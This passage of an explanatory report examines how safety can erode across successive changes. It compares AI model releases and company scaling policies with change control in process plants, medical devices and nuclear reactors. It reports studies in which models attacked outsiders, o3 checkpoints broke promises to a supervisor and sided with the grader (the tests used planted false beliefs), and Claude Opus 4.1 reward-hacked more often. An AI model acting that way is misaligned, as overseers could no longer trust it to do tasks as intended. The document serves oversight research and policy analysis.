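The zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect inability more than refusal. When that model stopped short of an attack, the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. For the two later GPT models, the reasons were mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The rise from 0 to 7 percent may therefore partly reflect greater skill.

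Neither series is a good example of creep, because the changes are too large. A developer who compared GPT-6 Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen a 25-point jump on this test. Comparing each model with the previous version works well for changes of that size, if somebody runs the right test.

### A gradual change within one training run

The closest match to a gradual decline comes from the training of a single model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, the automated program that marks its answers. Both motives usually lead to the same behavior, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

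The researchers separated the effect of what a grader rewards from the effect of what company leaders want by giving the model false beliefs about both. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who want honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but they needed that tool to complete the task.

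An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap between the two rates had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

That experiment compared only two checkpoints, but the researchers used all four in a larger one about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was strong and nearly continuous in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

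This shows that an unwanted tendency can build up gradually during training, but it doesn't show that this has happened in released models. OpenAI did not release these checkpoints, the training run included no safety training, and nobody reviewed and approved each stage as they would an update.

### Capability grows in modest steps

AI models have improved much more consistently in capability than in safety. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When companies release models more often, a comparison between successive models tends to show less of that rise.

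The intervals between successive models are short. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026. OpenAI released at least GPT-5.1, 5.4 and 5.5 between them, so its releases were on average no more than 12 weeks apart. The Chinese company MiniMax went from M2.1 to M3 between 20 December 2025 and 2 June 2026, with M2.5 and M2.7 in between, averaging about one release every eight weeks.

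| Time between releases | Average gain per release (points) | Gain after two years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 2 | 28 |
| 12 weeks | 3 | 28 |
| 1 year | 14 | 28 |

Suppose a developer's models improve as fast as the index rises, and it reviews its safeguards only when a new model beats the last one by 10 points. If it released one model a year, every release would prompt a review, but if it released one every 12 weeks, none would, even though the total gain after two years would be the same. The example assumes equal steps, while real models advance unevenly and the best score on the index can pass from one company to another. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger.

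Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous without making it more willing to do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors. If it is mainly practical obstacles that stop a model, each improvement in its skills removes some of them, and a test of willingness alone would not detect the added danger.

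### Movement in both directions

Successive AI models have become safer in some cases and less safe in others, often by large amounts. Secure coding has improved, refusals have become more common in some cases and less common in others, and attacks on outsiders have fallen in one company's models and risen in another's. Nobody has yet published results showing a series of released models losing a little safety at every step, on a test precise enough to rule out chance.

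The GPT models come closest to showing a consistent decline. Ford and colleagues found that GPT-5 was easier to attack than GPT-4o, Li and colleagues found more rule-breaking in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.1, and AISI measured higher attack rates for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.5. But the three studies measured different behaviour under different conditions, so their results don't form a single series. GPT models also became better at writing secure code over much of the same period.

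The lack of clear examples is only weak evidence that creep is rare, because most of these studies could not have detected it. If each release lost half a percentage point, as in the refusal example, the third release would score only one point below the first. The tests with 80 runs or a few hundred prompts per model would miss that difference. The secure coding study, with 11,900 programs per model, is much more sensitive, and it found overall improvement in all seven families.

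## How hazardous industries keep count of accumulated change

Outside researchers see only some of an AI company's updates, and their tests are usually too small to detect slight losses. The operator of a hazardous plant can track accumulated change more easily, because its own files should list every change it approved. Operators and regulators use such records to re-examine the whole plant every few years, conduct special studies of creeping change, or compare each change with a fixed reference.

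### Reviewing the whole plant every five years

The American process-safety rule that governs single changes also requires employers to update and revalidate each hazard study at least every five years, checking that it matches the process as it now runs. In Britain, operators of the most hazardous onshore sites must review their safety reports at least every five years, and offshore operators must do the same with their safety cases.

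A revalidation team typically begins by collecting the last study, the changes approved since then, reports of accidents and near misses, and earlier recommendations. It then checks the drawings against the equipment, works through the plant section by section, and records any new hazards or missing safeguards. American employers must keep every hazard study and revalidation for the life of the process, so a team can in principle look back to the first one.

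Five years between reviews is a long gap if changes come quickly. Suppose the invented plant made its ten changes at even intervals over eight years. A review after five years would have come just after the sixth change, when the plant still had 85 of its original 250 kilowatts of spare cooling. The next review would have been due after ten years, two years after the spare cooling ran out.

### Updating the old study or starting again

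The team must also decide whether to update the old study or redo it. In an update, the team keeps the old study and reconsiders the parts that later changes or incidents have affected. In a redo, it starts again with blank worksheets. Even updating a HAZOP typically takes several days or weeks, according to the Energy Institute, and a redo takes longer. The CCPS guidelines on revalidation also allow a mixture, so a team can redo the unit that has changed most and update the rest.

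Updating makes sense if the old study was thorough and the plant has changed little. Otherwise the team may carry old mistakes forward, because it examines recent changes more closely than the pages it keeps. The invented plant's first study might have listed spare cooling capacity as the safeguard against a heatwave that takes away 100 kilowatts, which was correct when the plant had 250 kilowatts to spare. None of the first six changes used more than 40 kilowatts, so a team that considered them one at a time could have left the entry alone, even though it would have been wrong with only 85 kilowatts left.

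Williams carried out hazard studies at its Geismar plant every five years, in 2001, 2006 and 2011. The regular schedule did not help, because the 2011 team trusted an earlier record listing locks that did not exist.

Redoing the study avoids some of these errors, but a new team may miss a hazard that the old team found, or remove a safeguard because nobody remembers the reason for it. It may also judge 85 kilowatts of spare cooling acceptable without noticing that there used to be 250. The team could reduce these risks by redoing the study first and then comparing the results with the oldest full study on file. None of this helps if the reviewers make serious mistakes, as those who wrote the Nimrod's safety case did.

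### A hazard study aimed at creeping change

Britain's safety regulator ran a programme on ageing offshore platforms, Key Programme 4, and found that the industry had too few systems for dealing with creeping change. The Energy Institute then commissioned a method for identifying such change, called creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID). This quick screening study can cover a whole site in about a day. Operators use it alongside a slower, more detailed conventional hazard study.

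The method uses keywords and questions to prompt discussion. Goff and Holroyd, who developed it, grouped them into four themes:

- changes to equipment and infrastructure
- changes to the process
- changes to the workforce and organization
- ageing of the plant

The team includes engineers from several disciplines, managers, and the people who operate and maintain the equipment. A chair leads the discussion and a scribe records it. Goff and Holroyd recommend a chair who is not directly involved in the plant, and ground rules that protect people who raise awkward subjects. For each keyword, the team describes what has changed, what problems could follow and which safeguards exist. It then assigns any further work to a named person, with a deadline and a priority. Specialists look into the harder questions after the meeting.

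The energy company E.ON uses a later version of the method. The table pairs some of its prompts with warning signs from the cases described earlier.

| Prompt in E.ON's version | Matching sign in an earlier case |
|---|---|
| Are leaks increasing? | The Nimrod fleet went from about 10 fuel leaks a year to about 40 |
| How many alarms and gauges do staff ignore or find unreliable? | Altona ran its caustic wash with an alarm active and an analyser sometimes out of action |
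| Are the drawings up to date? | Geismar's drawings did not show the new valves |
| Do many changes affect the same system? | All ten changes in the invented plant reduced the same cooling margin |

The match is good partly because the method's developers drew on past accidents, including the Nimrod's, when they chose what to ask about. A prompt also only starts a conversation, so someone in the room has to know the answer or look it up.

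### What the three pilot studies found

Goff and Holroyd tried the method at three sites owned by the energy company Centrica. At a gas-fired power station, the simplest of the three, the team spent half a day on the whole site and half a day on the steam dump, which gets rid of surplus steam. At an onshore gas terminal, which was much more complicated, the team covered only one module in a full day. At an offshore gas storage facility, they covered the entire installation in a day.

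The steam dump was a clear example of creeping change. It was weakening with age, and because the station now ran differently, staff used it more often than its designers had intended. This combination is dangerous, and neither change would necessarily appear in a request to modify the equipment.

Most of the other problems the researchers list were organizational gaps. One safety study had stalled because the person doing it moved to another post. Nobody had considered human factors (how people would actually use the equipment) in one new design. Sites also needed better planning to replace experienced staff and clearer rules for overriding trips, the devices that shut equipment down automatically. A company would want to know about these problems, but few of them are examples of approved modifications adding up.

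The pilots also showed how much the result depends on who attends. Hardly anyone who worked offshore could come to the meeting about the storage facility. One field superintendent joined for the afternoon and told the others a great deal they did not know. Large teams brought more points of view, but they tended to have several conversations at the same time. The method also worked better on a whole site or a large section of plant than on a single piece of equipment, because there were more changes to discuss.

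In the first two pilots, the team scored some problems on how often they might happen and how bad the results could be, then multiplied the two scores. Goff and Holroyd later dropped the scores because they added little to the outcome. The team still ranked follow-up actions as high, medium or low priority.

Scoring problems separately does little to reveal how they add up. Suppose a weak pump and an unreliable alarm each score 6, and the company investigates anything above 10. Neither problem is investigated, even if the alarm is the operators' only warning that the pump has failed.

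### E.ON's version and the missing evidence

*Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes how the regulator and E.ON adapted the method. E.ON runs many small power sites, often with one team in charge of several, so it split the study into one set of prompts for the organization and another for each site. It chose where to start by considering the number of modifications and incidents at each site and how dangerous the site was.

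The team asked about changes over the previous five years, because people could be expected to remember that far back. A five-year limit can miss slow creep. It would leave out the early changes at the invented plant, and at Altona it would have left out the switch to Neutramine D, eight years before the contamination. A team with a complete record of changes would not need to rely on memory.

E.ON also skipped changes that had gone through management of change, assuming that reviewers had already dealt with the risks. That assumption may be reasonable for each change taken separately, since E.ON audits the procedure periodically. But for AI models, the changes that matter most are the ones somebody reviewed and approved, and this approach excludes them.

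In one published entry from the pilot site, staff had moved a heat detector away from a boiler because the boiler's normal heat kept setting it off. They followed the manufacturer's advice, but the move did not go through the management of change procedure. The team rated the danger as high because the detector might now miss a fire, and asked for an independent assessment of the new position. In another entry, the site had upgraded a bund, a barrier that contains spills. That change had gone through the procedure, so the team did not pursue it further.

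The entry most like the invented plant concerned a boiler that recovers waste heat. The site had made many changes to it, and the team could have skipped them because they had all gone through management of change. But in response to a prompt about whether there had been a lot of changes, the team recommended revalidating the boiler's HAZOP to take account of them all. The number of changes was reason enough to look again, so the team did not have to show that any one of them was dangerous.

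E.ON plans to repeat the study every five years. It may also send the managers of high-risk sites a yearly questionnaire to see whether any site needs a study sooner, for example because the plant is changing quickly.

There is no good evidence of how well the method works. The published trials cover four sites, and the people who developed or ran the trials also wrote the reports. Holroyd and colleagues describe better communication between departments, clearer priorities and a more questioning attitude among staff, but they do not measure any of these. Nobody has published figures on how many serious problems the method misses, or shown that sites that use it have fewer accidents. A company could start by running the one-day study just before a full redo of the HAZOP, with a different team for each. It could then count how many of the serious problems found by the HAZOP team had also been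 found in the one-day study.

### Comparing each software change with the last cleared device

Periodic studies find accumulated change after it has happened. Comparing every change with a fixed reference can reveal it sooner. The FDA recommends this comparison for many moderate-risk medical devices, which reach the market through a process called clearance. To get clearance, the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, usually without the fuller evidence that the FDA requires for the riskiest devices.

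FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains what to do when the manufacturer later alters the software. (A 510(k) is the application for clearance.) The advice is not legally binding, and it works like this:

1. The manufacturer compares the changed device with the version in its most recent clearance, even if it has released several updates since then.
2. It considers whether the difference could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including through side effects that nobody intended.
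3. If the answer is no, it tests the software, and it reconsiders the answer if the tests produce any surprises.
4. If the answer is still no, it records the change and keeps the cleared version as the reference for the next one.
5. Once the cumulative effect of the changes is significant, it applies for a new clearance.

The new application should describe the change that made it necessary, along with earlier changes to anything the original application would have covered, which makes it close to a cumulative baseline. A manufacturer that makes several changes at once should assess them both separately and together. Significant improvements count as well as significant declines, so the comparison also covers a device that has become much more powerful.

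A hypothetical heart monitor sounds an alarm after five seconds of dangerous rhythm. Its manufacturer decides that lengthening this delay by more than two seconds could harm patients. Each update makes the software better at ignoring false signals but adds 0.6 seconds to the delay.

| Version | Delay (seconds) | Added since previous version | Added since last clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version | 5.0 | – | – |
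| Update 1 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Update 2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Update 3 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Update 4 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous one, no change would reach the two-second limit. The fourth update exceeds the limit when compared with the cleared version, which leads to a new application.

But the reference is fixed only between clearances. If the FDA clears the version with a delay of 7.4 seconds, that version becomes the new reference, and four more updates of the same size would bring the delay to 9.8 seconds. The protection depends on how carefully the FDA examines the total at each new clearance.

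Small increases in the chance of a software failure are harder to add up than seconds of delay. The FDA notes that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of such a failure, because software failures are systematic and recur whenever the same conditions do. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. This is cautious for a single change that could kill a patient. But if ten updates each make the same serious failure slightly more likely, its severity stays the same, so a rating based only on severity cannot show that the risk has grown.

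### Chains of devices that resemble earlier ones

New devices are also cleared by comparison, but the reference is much looser. The manufacturer can choose any legally marketed device of a suitable kind, called the predicate. That device may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older one, and so on back to devices on sale in 1976, when the modern American law on medical devices began. An expert committee examined the system in the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011).

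The committee found that the FDA did not have the records to trace these chains. It also pointed out that the first device in a chain may never have been properly assessed. Reviewers judge whether a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, but that comparison is of little use if nobody knows how safe and effective the predicate was. Many of these chains may therefore contain no version that anyone fully assessed.

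This resembles bio-creep in drug trials, since each product can serve as the standard for the next. But a manufacturer does not have to compare its product with the latest device or the best one. A cleared device normally remains available as a predicate unless the authorities ban it or force it off the market for breaking the law. The FDA estimated that manufacturers had stopped selling, or never sold, 29 percent of cleared devices, yet new products could still cite them. The FDA did not know how many had disappeared because of safety problems and how many because they sold badly.

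The system allows manufacturers to improve their devices but doesn't require it. A new device can be better than its predicate and still count as equivalent, which is reasonable, because progress would be difficult if manufacturers had to match the devices of 1976 closely. When Congress wrote this use of comparison into law in 1990, a committee report argued that standards would rise slowly as the devices on the market improved. However, a product that is worse than most of its current rivals can still pass by matching an old one.

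The evidence of harm is suggestive at best. An FDA analysis found more reports of injuries and malfunctions, on average, for devices whose applications cited more than five predicates. Such devices may also be more complicated, which could explain the difference without creep.

The committee also warned that a series of minor design changes could lead to "device 'creep'", in which the product on sale differs significantly from the one the FDA cleared. The 2017 advice addresses this by having manufacturers compare each software update with the last cleared version of the same device. It does not cover changes that built up through the chain of earlier clearances leading to that version.

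### When is an increase in nuclear risk "minimal"?

Nuclear regulators can set numerical limits because engineers routinely calculate how much radiation an accident could release and how often it might happen. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set no numerical limit for accident frequency in its rule allowing "minimal" increases. The rule also uses a reference point that changes over time.

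The NRC also accepted industry guidance that operators need not count an increase in probability if it is so slight or uncertain that nobody can reasonably conclude it has happened. This is sensible for a single change, since engineers could otherwise argue endlessly about trivial effects. But over many changes, the rule has the same weakness as the AI test that was too small to detect a 0.2-point loss. Each increase is counted as zero, so the recorded total stays at zero even if the real total has grown.

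The NRC counts a change as minimal only if it adds no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated radiation dose and the legal limit, so the allowed increase shrinks as the dose approaches the limit. For example, if control room operators would receive 4 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in an accident and the limit is 5 rem, a minimal change can add only 0.1 rem. In one of the NRC's examples, a change that added 0.5 rem failed this test even though the total stayed below the limit.

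If every change uses its full allowance, the dose after n changes is:

dose = L − (L − D) × 0.9ⁿ

L is the limit and D is the starting dose. The dose never reaches the limit, but it can come close. Suppose the limit is 300 rem and, before the first change, an accident would give a person at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem. The first change can add 27.5 rem. After ten such changes the dose could be about 204 rem, eight times the original, although each change was "minimal" compared with the plant as it was just before.

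The NRC's review guidelines set a lower ceiling for some accidents. For a fuel-handling accident it is 75 rem, so a second change of this size would have to be made slightly smaller, and a third would be too much. A ceiling on the total therefore stops the accumulation much earlier than the shrinking allowance does.

The moving reference has one advantage over a baseline fixed at opening day, which is that it protects improvements. Some companies complained that if a plant reduced its calculated dose and later made a change that raised it again, that change might count as more than minimal, even though it would have passed if the plant had never improved.

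### Adding a limit on total risk

A separate NRC guide for larger decisions, Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers both the size of a change and the total risk. The third revision is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide's main measure is core-damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that severely damages the reactor's fuel. The table gives the limits as expected accidents per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

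| Increase from the change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | "Very small": the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | The NRC will consider it only if the total can reasonably be shown to be below 100 |
| More than 10 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The NRC describes all these figures as approximate. Operators must also show that the plant keeps enough safety margin and several independent layers of protection.

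Suppose a reactor starts with a core-damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years, and its operator makes a series of changes that each add 0.8 per million. Each change counts as "very small" because it adds less than 1 per million. The last column shows how the guide would treat all the changes so far if the operator proposed them together.

| Changes | Total added | Core-damage frequency | Treatment as a single change |
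|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20.8 | Very small |
| 2 | 1.6 | 21.6 | Total must be below 100 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 28.0 | Total must be below 100 |
| 13 | 10.4 | 30.4 | Not normally considered |
| 100 | 80.0 | 100.0 | Not normally considered |

Ten very small changes raise the risk by 40 percent. If the operator proposed them together, they would fall into the middle band, and the operator would have to show that the total risk is acceptable. Here it is acceptable, because 28 is well below the limit of 100. The limit on total risk would not stop the series until the hundredth change, when the risk had risen fivefold. The limit prevents the worst outcome, but a plant can become much less safe before reaching it.

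Even that protection is incomplete, because the NRC does not require a calculation of the total for a very small change. If there are signs that the total may be well above 100, such as a known weakness in the plant or a poor operating history, the operator should look for ways to reduce the risk instead of increasing it. However, a gradual rise might not produce either of these signs.

The guide deals with accumulated change mainly through record-keeping. Ideally, the operator's risk calculation already includes all earlier changes. If some are missing, the operator should list the ones it has submitted to the NRC, with the added risk from each and the parts of the plant it affects. It should also describe any effects it could not quantify. If the risk comes close to one of the limits, the operator should explain the cumulative effect of past changes and the trend.

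An early draft of the guide put more emphasis on accumulation. One of its main principles was that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" should be small (NRC, 1997). The corresponding principle in the 2018 revision mentions only the increases, although the guide says elsewhere that decisions should track and consider their cumulative effect. The guide sets no numerical limit on the total increase since a fixed date. A limit of 10 per million on that total would have stopped the series in the table at the thirteenth change instead of the hundredth.

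### Why the limit depends on a risk model

A core-damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years means one accident in 50,000 years of operation, and an increase of 0.8 per million means one extra accident in 1.25 million years. Such accidents are too rare for engineers to measure these frequencies by watching a reactor, so they calculate them with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. They then work out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to be damaged, and estimate the probability of each failure. Multiplying the frequency of a starting event by the probabilities of the failures that follow gives the frequency of one accident sequence, and adding up the sequences gives the total.

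In a simplified, invented example, a plant loses its outside power supply once every 25 years. The core is damaged if the plant's two backup generators and its steam-driven pump all fail. The operator proposes two changes: testing the generators less often, and replacing the pump with a less reliable one.

| Plant | Chance that both generators fail | Chance that the pump fails | Core damage per million years |
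|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.4 |
| Fewer generator tests only | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.2 |
| Different pump only | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10 | 0.8 |
| Both changes | 3 in 10,000 | 2 in 10 | 2.4 |

By itself, the change to the tests adds 0.8 and the new pump adds 0.4, so both count as very small. Together they add 2.0, more than the 1.2 from summing the separate figures, because each change makes the other more dangerous. A model of the whole plant that includes both changes would capture this interaction, which a list of separately calculated increases would miss. The ten changes in the earlier example add up exactly only because the example assumes they do not interact.

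The model can show only the interactions that engineers have put into it. It would have shown the danger in the Nimrod's hot duct if somebody had included both the heat and the chance of a fuel overflow. The NRC acknowledges that some combined effects are difficult to model, and that nobody can yet calculate how the quality of an organization's management affects the risk. Estimates of individual failure rates are also uncertain. Comparing two versions of the same model reduces some of this uncertainty, because errors in the parts that a change does not affect largely cancel out. They do not cancel out in the estimate of total risk, so a plant could be closer to the limit than its calculation suggests.

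For this reason, operators should also monitor the equipment after a change to see whether it fails more often than the model assumed. The NRC worries most here about programmes that affect a whole class of equipment, such as less frequent testing of valves throughout the plant. Many valves might then deteriorate in the same way, and several could fail together. Monitoring can give early warning because valves fail far more often than reactor cores suffer damage.

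The NRC has so far kept these calculations mostly separate from the rule on minimal increases. When it consulted on that rule in late 1998, some commenters suggested using the guide's figures to decide what was minimal. The NRC declined in the final 1999 rule, partly because the rule covered a defined set of accidents, while the guide covered overall risk, including more severe accidents. In July 2026 it proposed letting operators use risk calculations to show that a change is no more than minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Operators would then more often put a number on increases they now describe only in words, and those that kept the numbers could add them up.

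## When AI companies and laws require a full reassessment

Regulators tell medical device makers and reactor operators what baseline to compare a change with. AI companies have mostly chosen their own baselines, in published policies on catastrophic risk, though Europe and California now have rules too.

Most of these rules have two stages. First, a trigger, such as a set amount of time or progress, determines when the company must assess a model in full. The company then compares the model with an absolute limit, usually a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous skill that calls for stronger safeguards. A series of small updates can delay reassessment if the trigger applies to each update separately, but not if it covers everything since the last full assessment.

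### Anthropic's first rule

Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September, required the company to test for dangerous capabilities both every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute". This is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to build an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. A better method therefore counts as extra compute, even if it uses no more chips.

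Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. Suppose a model with 100 units of effective compute falls just short of the warning level. The next test is due at 400 units and the danger begins at about 600, so the company should find out in time.

Splitting the work into small updates would not have avoided the test. Four updates that each raise effective compute by 50 percent would take the model from 100 units to 150, 225, 338 and then 506, passing 400 on the fourth update.

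### Why Anthropic lengthened the interval

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thoroughness and better methods. According to Anthropic's update page (2026), the latest round of tests had finished three days late because the teams were still improving them. Some tests had also left out standard ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. A rushed test can miss a dangerous skill, so the company had a reasonable argument for taking longer.

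Under the new rule, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to risk
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements

Anthropic used calendar time for the second because it had no good way to measure those improvements. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time. Small updates still added up, because Anthropic compared a model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, however many versions it had released since.

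The same revision removed the fixed sixfold buffer, which Anthropic could not measure with confidence. Its staff would instead informally forecast how much a model might improve before the next round of testing. This weakened the fourfold trigger, because testing at every fourfold rise had been safe in theory only if a model was more than a fourfold rise away from being dangerous.

Critics pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, without saying how often. They also noted that the new rule set when an assessment had to start, while the old one had seemed to set when it had to finish. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did mean an assessment at least every six months. Others objected that the company was replacing fixed test results with its own judgment.

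Whether six months is too long depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with an example in which effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold.

| Growth in a year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
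| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 3.8 months |

At the slower rate, a model would stay within the old sixfold buffer for all six months. At the faster rate, it would exceed the buffer within six months, but the fourfold trigger would require a test in less than four months. The longer interval is therefore much easier to defend if the company also keeps a trigger based on measured progress.

### A release that needed no full assessment

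Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August 2025, three months after Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither condition when compared with Opus 4, so the policy required no new evaluations. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Anthropic still ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities and a shortened set of its other safety tests.

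Most results were the same or better. The model handled 98.8 percent of harmful requests safely, up from 97.3 percent, and it cooperated with serious misuse about 25 percent less often in simulated conversations. But it did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task properly. Although its average across those tests was unchanged, Anthropic thought it might be somewhat more likely than Opus 4 to exploit loopholes in real use.

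The decision seems reasonable for a modest update after three months. But Anthropic described its check of the model's behaviour as lightweight and aimed at unexpected large shifts, so it could easily have missed a small decline. The regression in reward hacking also did not affect whether Opus 4.1 needed a comprehensive assessment, because the policy counted only gains in capability and the passage of time. Under that policy, a model could have become slightly less honest with every update without triggering an earlier assessment.

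### From single assessments to Risk Reports

Anthropic briefly used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Because every new model was compared with Opus 4.5, a series of small improvements would eventually have added up to enough to require a report.

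Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had come close to some capability thresholds, but the available tests could not show whether they had crossed them. Version 3.0 required a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model Anthropic offered to the public and some it used only internally. Between reports, Anthropic had to publish a further analysis if it released a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report. Version 3.0 dropped the fourfold trigger and did not define "significantly" with a number.

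In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described flexibility as the new design's basic principle and argued that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

Anthropic has since changed the comparison again, apparently in May 2026, when it announced a refined approach to these extra analyses. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and the policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists it as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). A new public model now needs an extra analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the company has analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document.

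Suppose a gain of 10 points on a capability index counts as significant, each new model scores 6 points higher than the one before, and Anthropic analyses each model's risks in a system card. Model A appears in the latest Risk Report, and models B, C and D follow.

| Model | Gain since Risk Report | Gain since last analysed model | Extra analysis under version 3.0? | Extra analysis under version 3.4? |
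|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 6 | No | No |
| C | 12 | 6 | Yes | No |
| D | 18 | 6 | Yes | No |

Under version 3.0, the reference stayed fixed until the next Risk Report, whereas under version 3.4 it can move with every system card. This does little harm if each card examines the risks thoroughly, but a brief analysis may move the reference as far as a careful one.

The regular Risk Reports limit such a chain to about seven months. A report can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that cut-off might have to wait for the next report, six months after the first. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance so that its staff could write more thorough reports without adding last-minute changes.

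A Risk Report is broader than a test of one new model, since it must estimate the risk that remains after all the safeguards. It must also describe notable changes to those safeguards, but only those made since the previous report. A company that loosened a filter slightly before each report could disclose every change without stating how much it had loosened the filter overall.

Each report also builds on earlier evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. That experience is relevant, but it becomes weaker evidence as the models change, much as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying became weaker evidence about the aircraft after it was modified.

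### When the thresholds change

An absolute limit protects against creep only if it stays fixed. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and several changed the thresholds.

In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now reaches this threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic said the revision tracked the threat more closely. The same critic, thezvi, replied in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold was strictly harder to reach, which weakened the policy, and that Anthropic was wrong to call the change a clarification in that model's system card.

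In July Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. The company would not consider the threshold crossed as long as the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, and it reasoned that other factors might continue to hold progress back.

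Both changes may be improvements. But Anthropic records how each version of the policy differs from the one before, and its August Risk Report lists the changes since the previous report. Anyone who wants to know how far the thresholds have moved since 2023 has to compare the policy versions directly.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also began with numerical triggers for testing and later dropped them. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies revise these documents, and the details below come from the 2025 versions.

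The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated system with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards report does not address. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It sets no fixed interval between assessments.

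OpenAI therefore measures change against its existing reports on capabilities and safeguards, which are a better baseline than the version released last month. A series of small, expected gains could still go without a full assessment until the model had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Someone at OpenAI would have to notice when that happened, and staff who looked only at the latest gain might miss it.

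The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. It does not track sycophancy, so a slow rise in sycophancy would not trigger an assessment, however large it became.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework relies on early-warning tests. The company sets an alert level that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, with enough margin to cover progress until the next round of tests. It assesses a new frontier model before the first outside release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. The framework gives no number for a material improvement and does not specify which earlier version to compare against. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, a series of small gains would not prompt a new assessment until one of the regular tests set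 off an alert.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons. Companies can meet these duties by signing the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose safety chapter has the most detailed rules on reassessment. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, then send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable.

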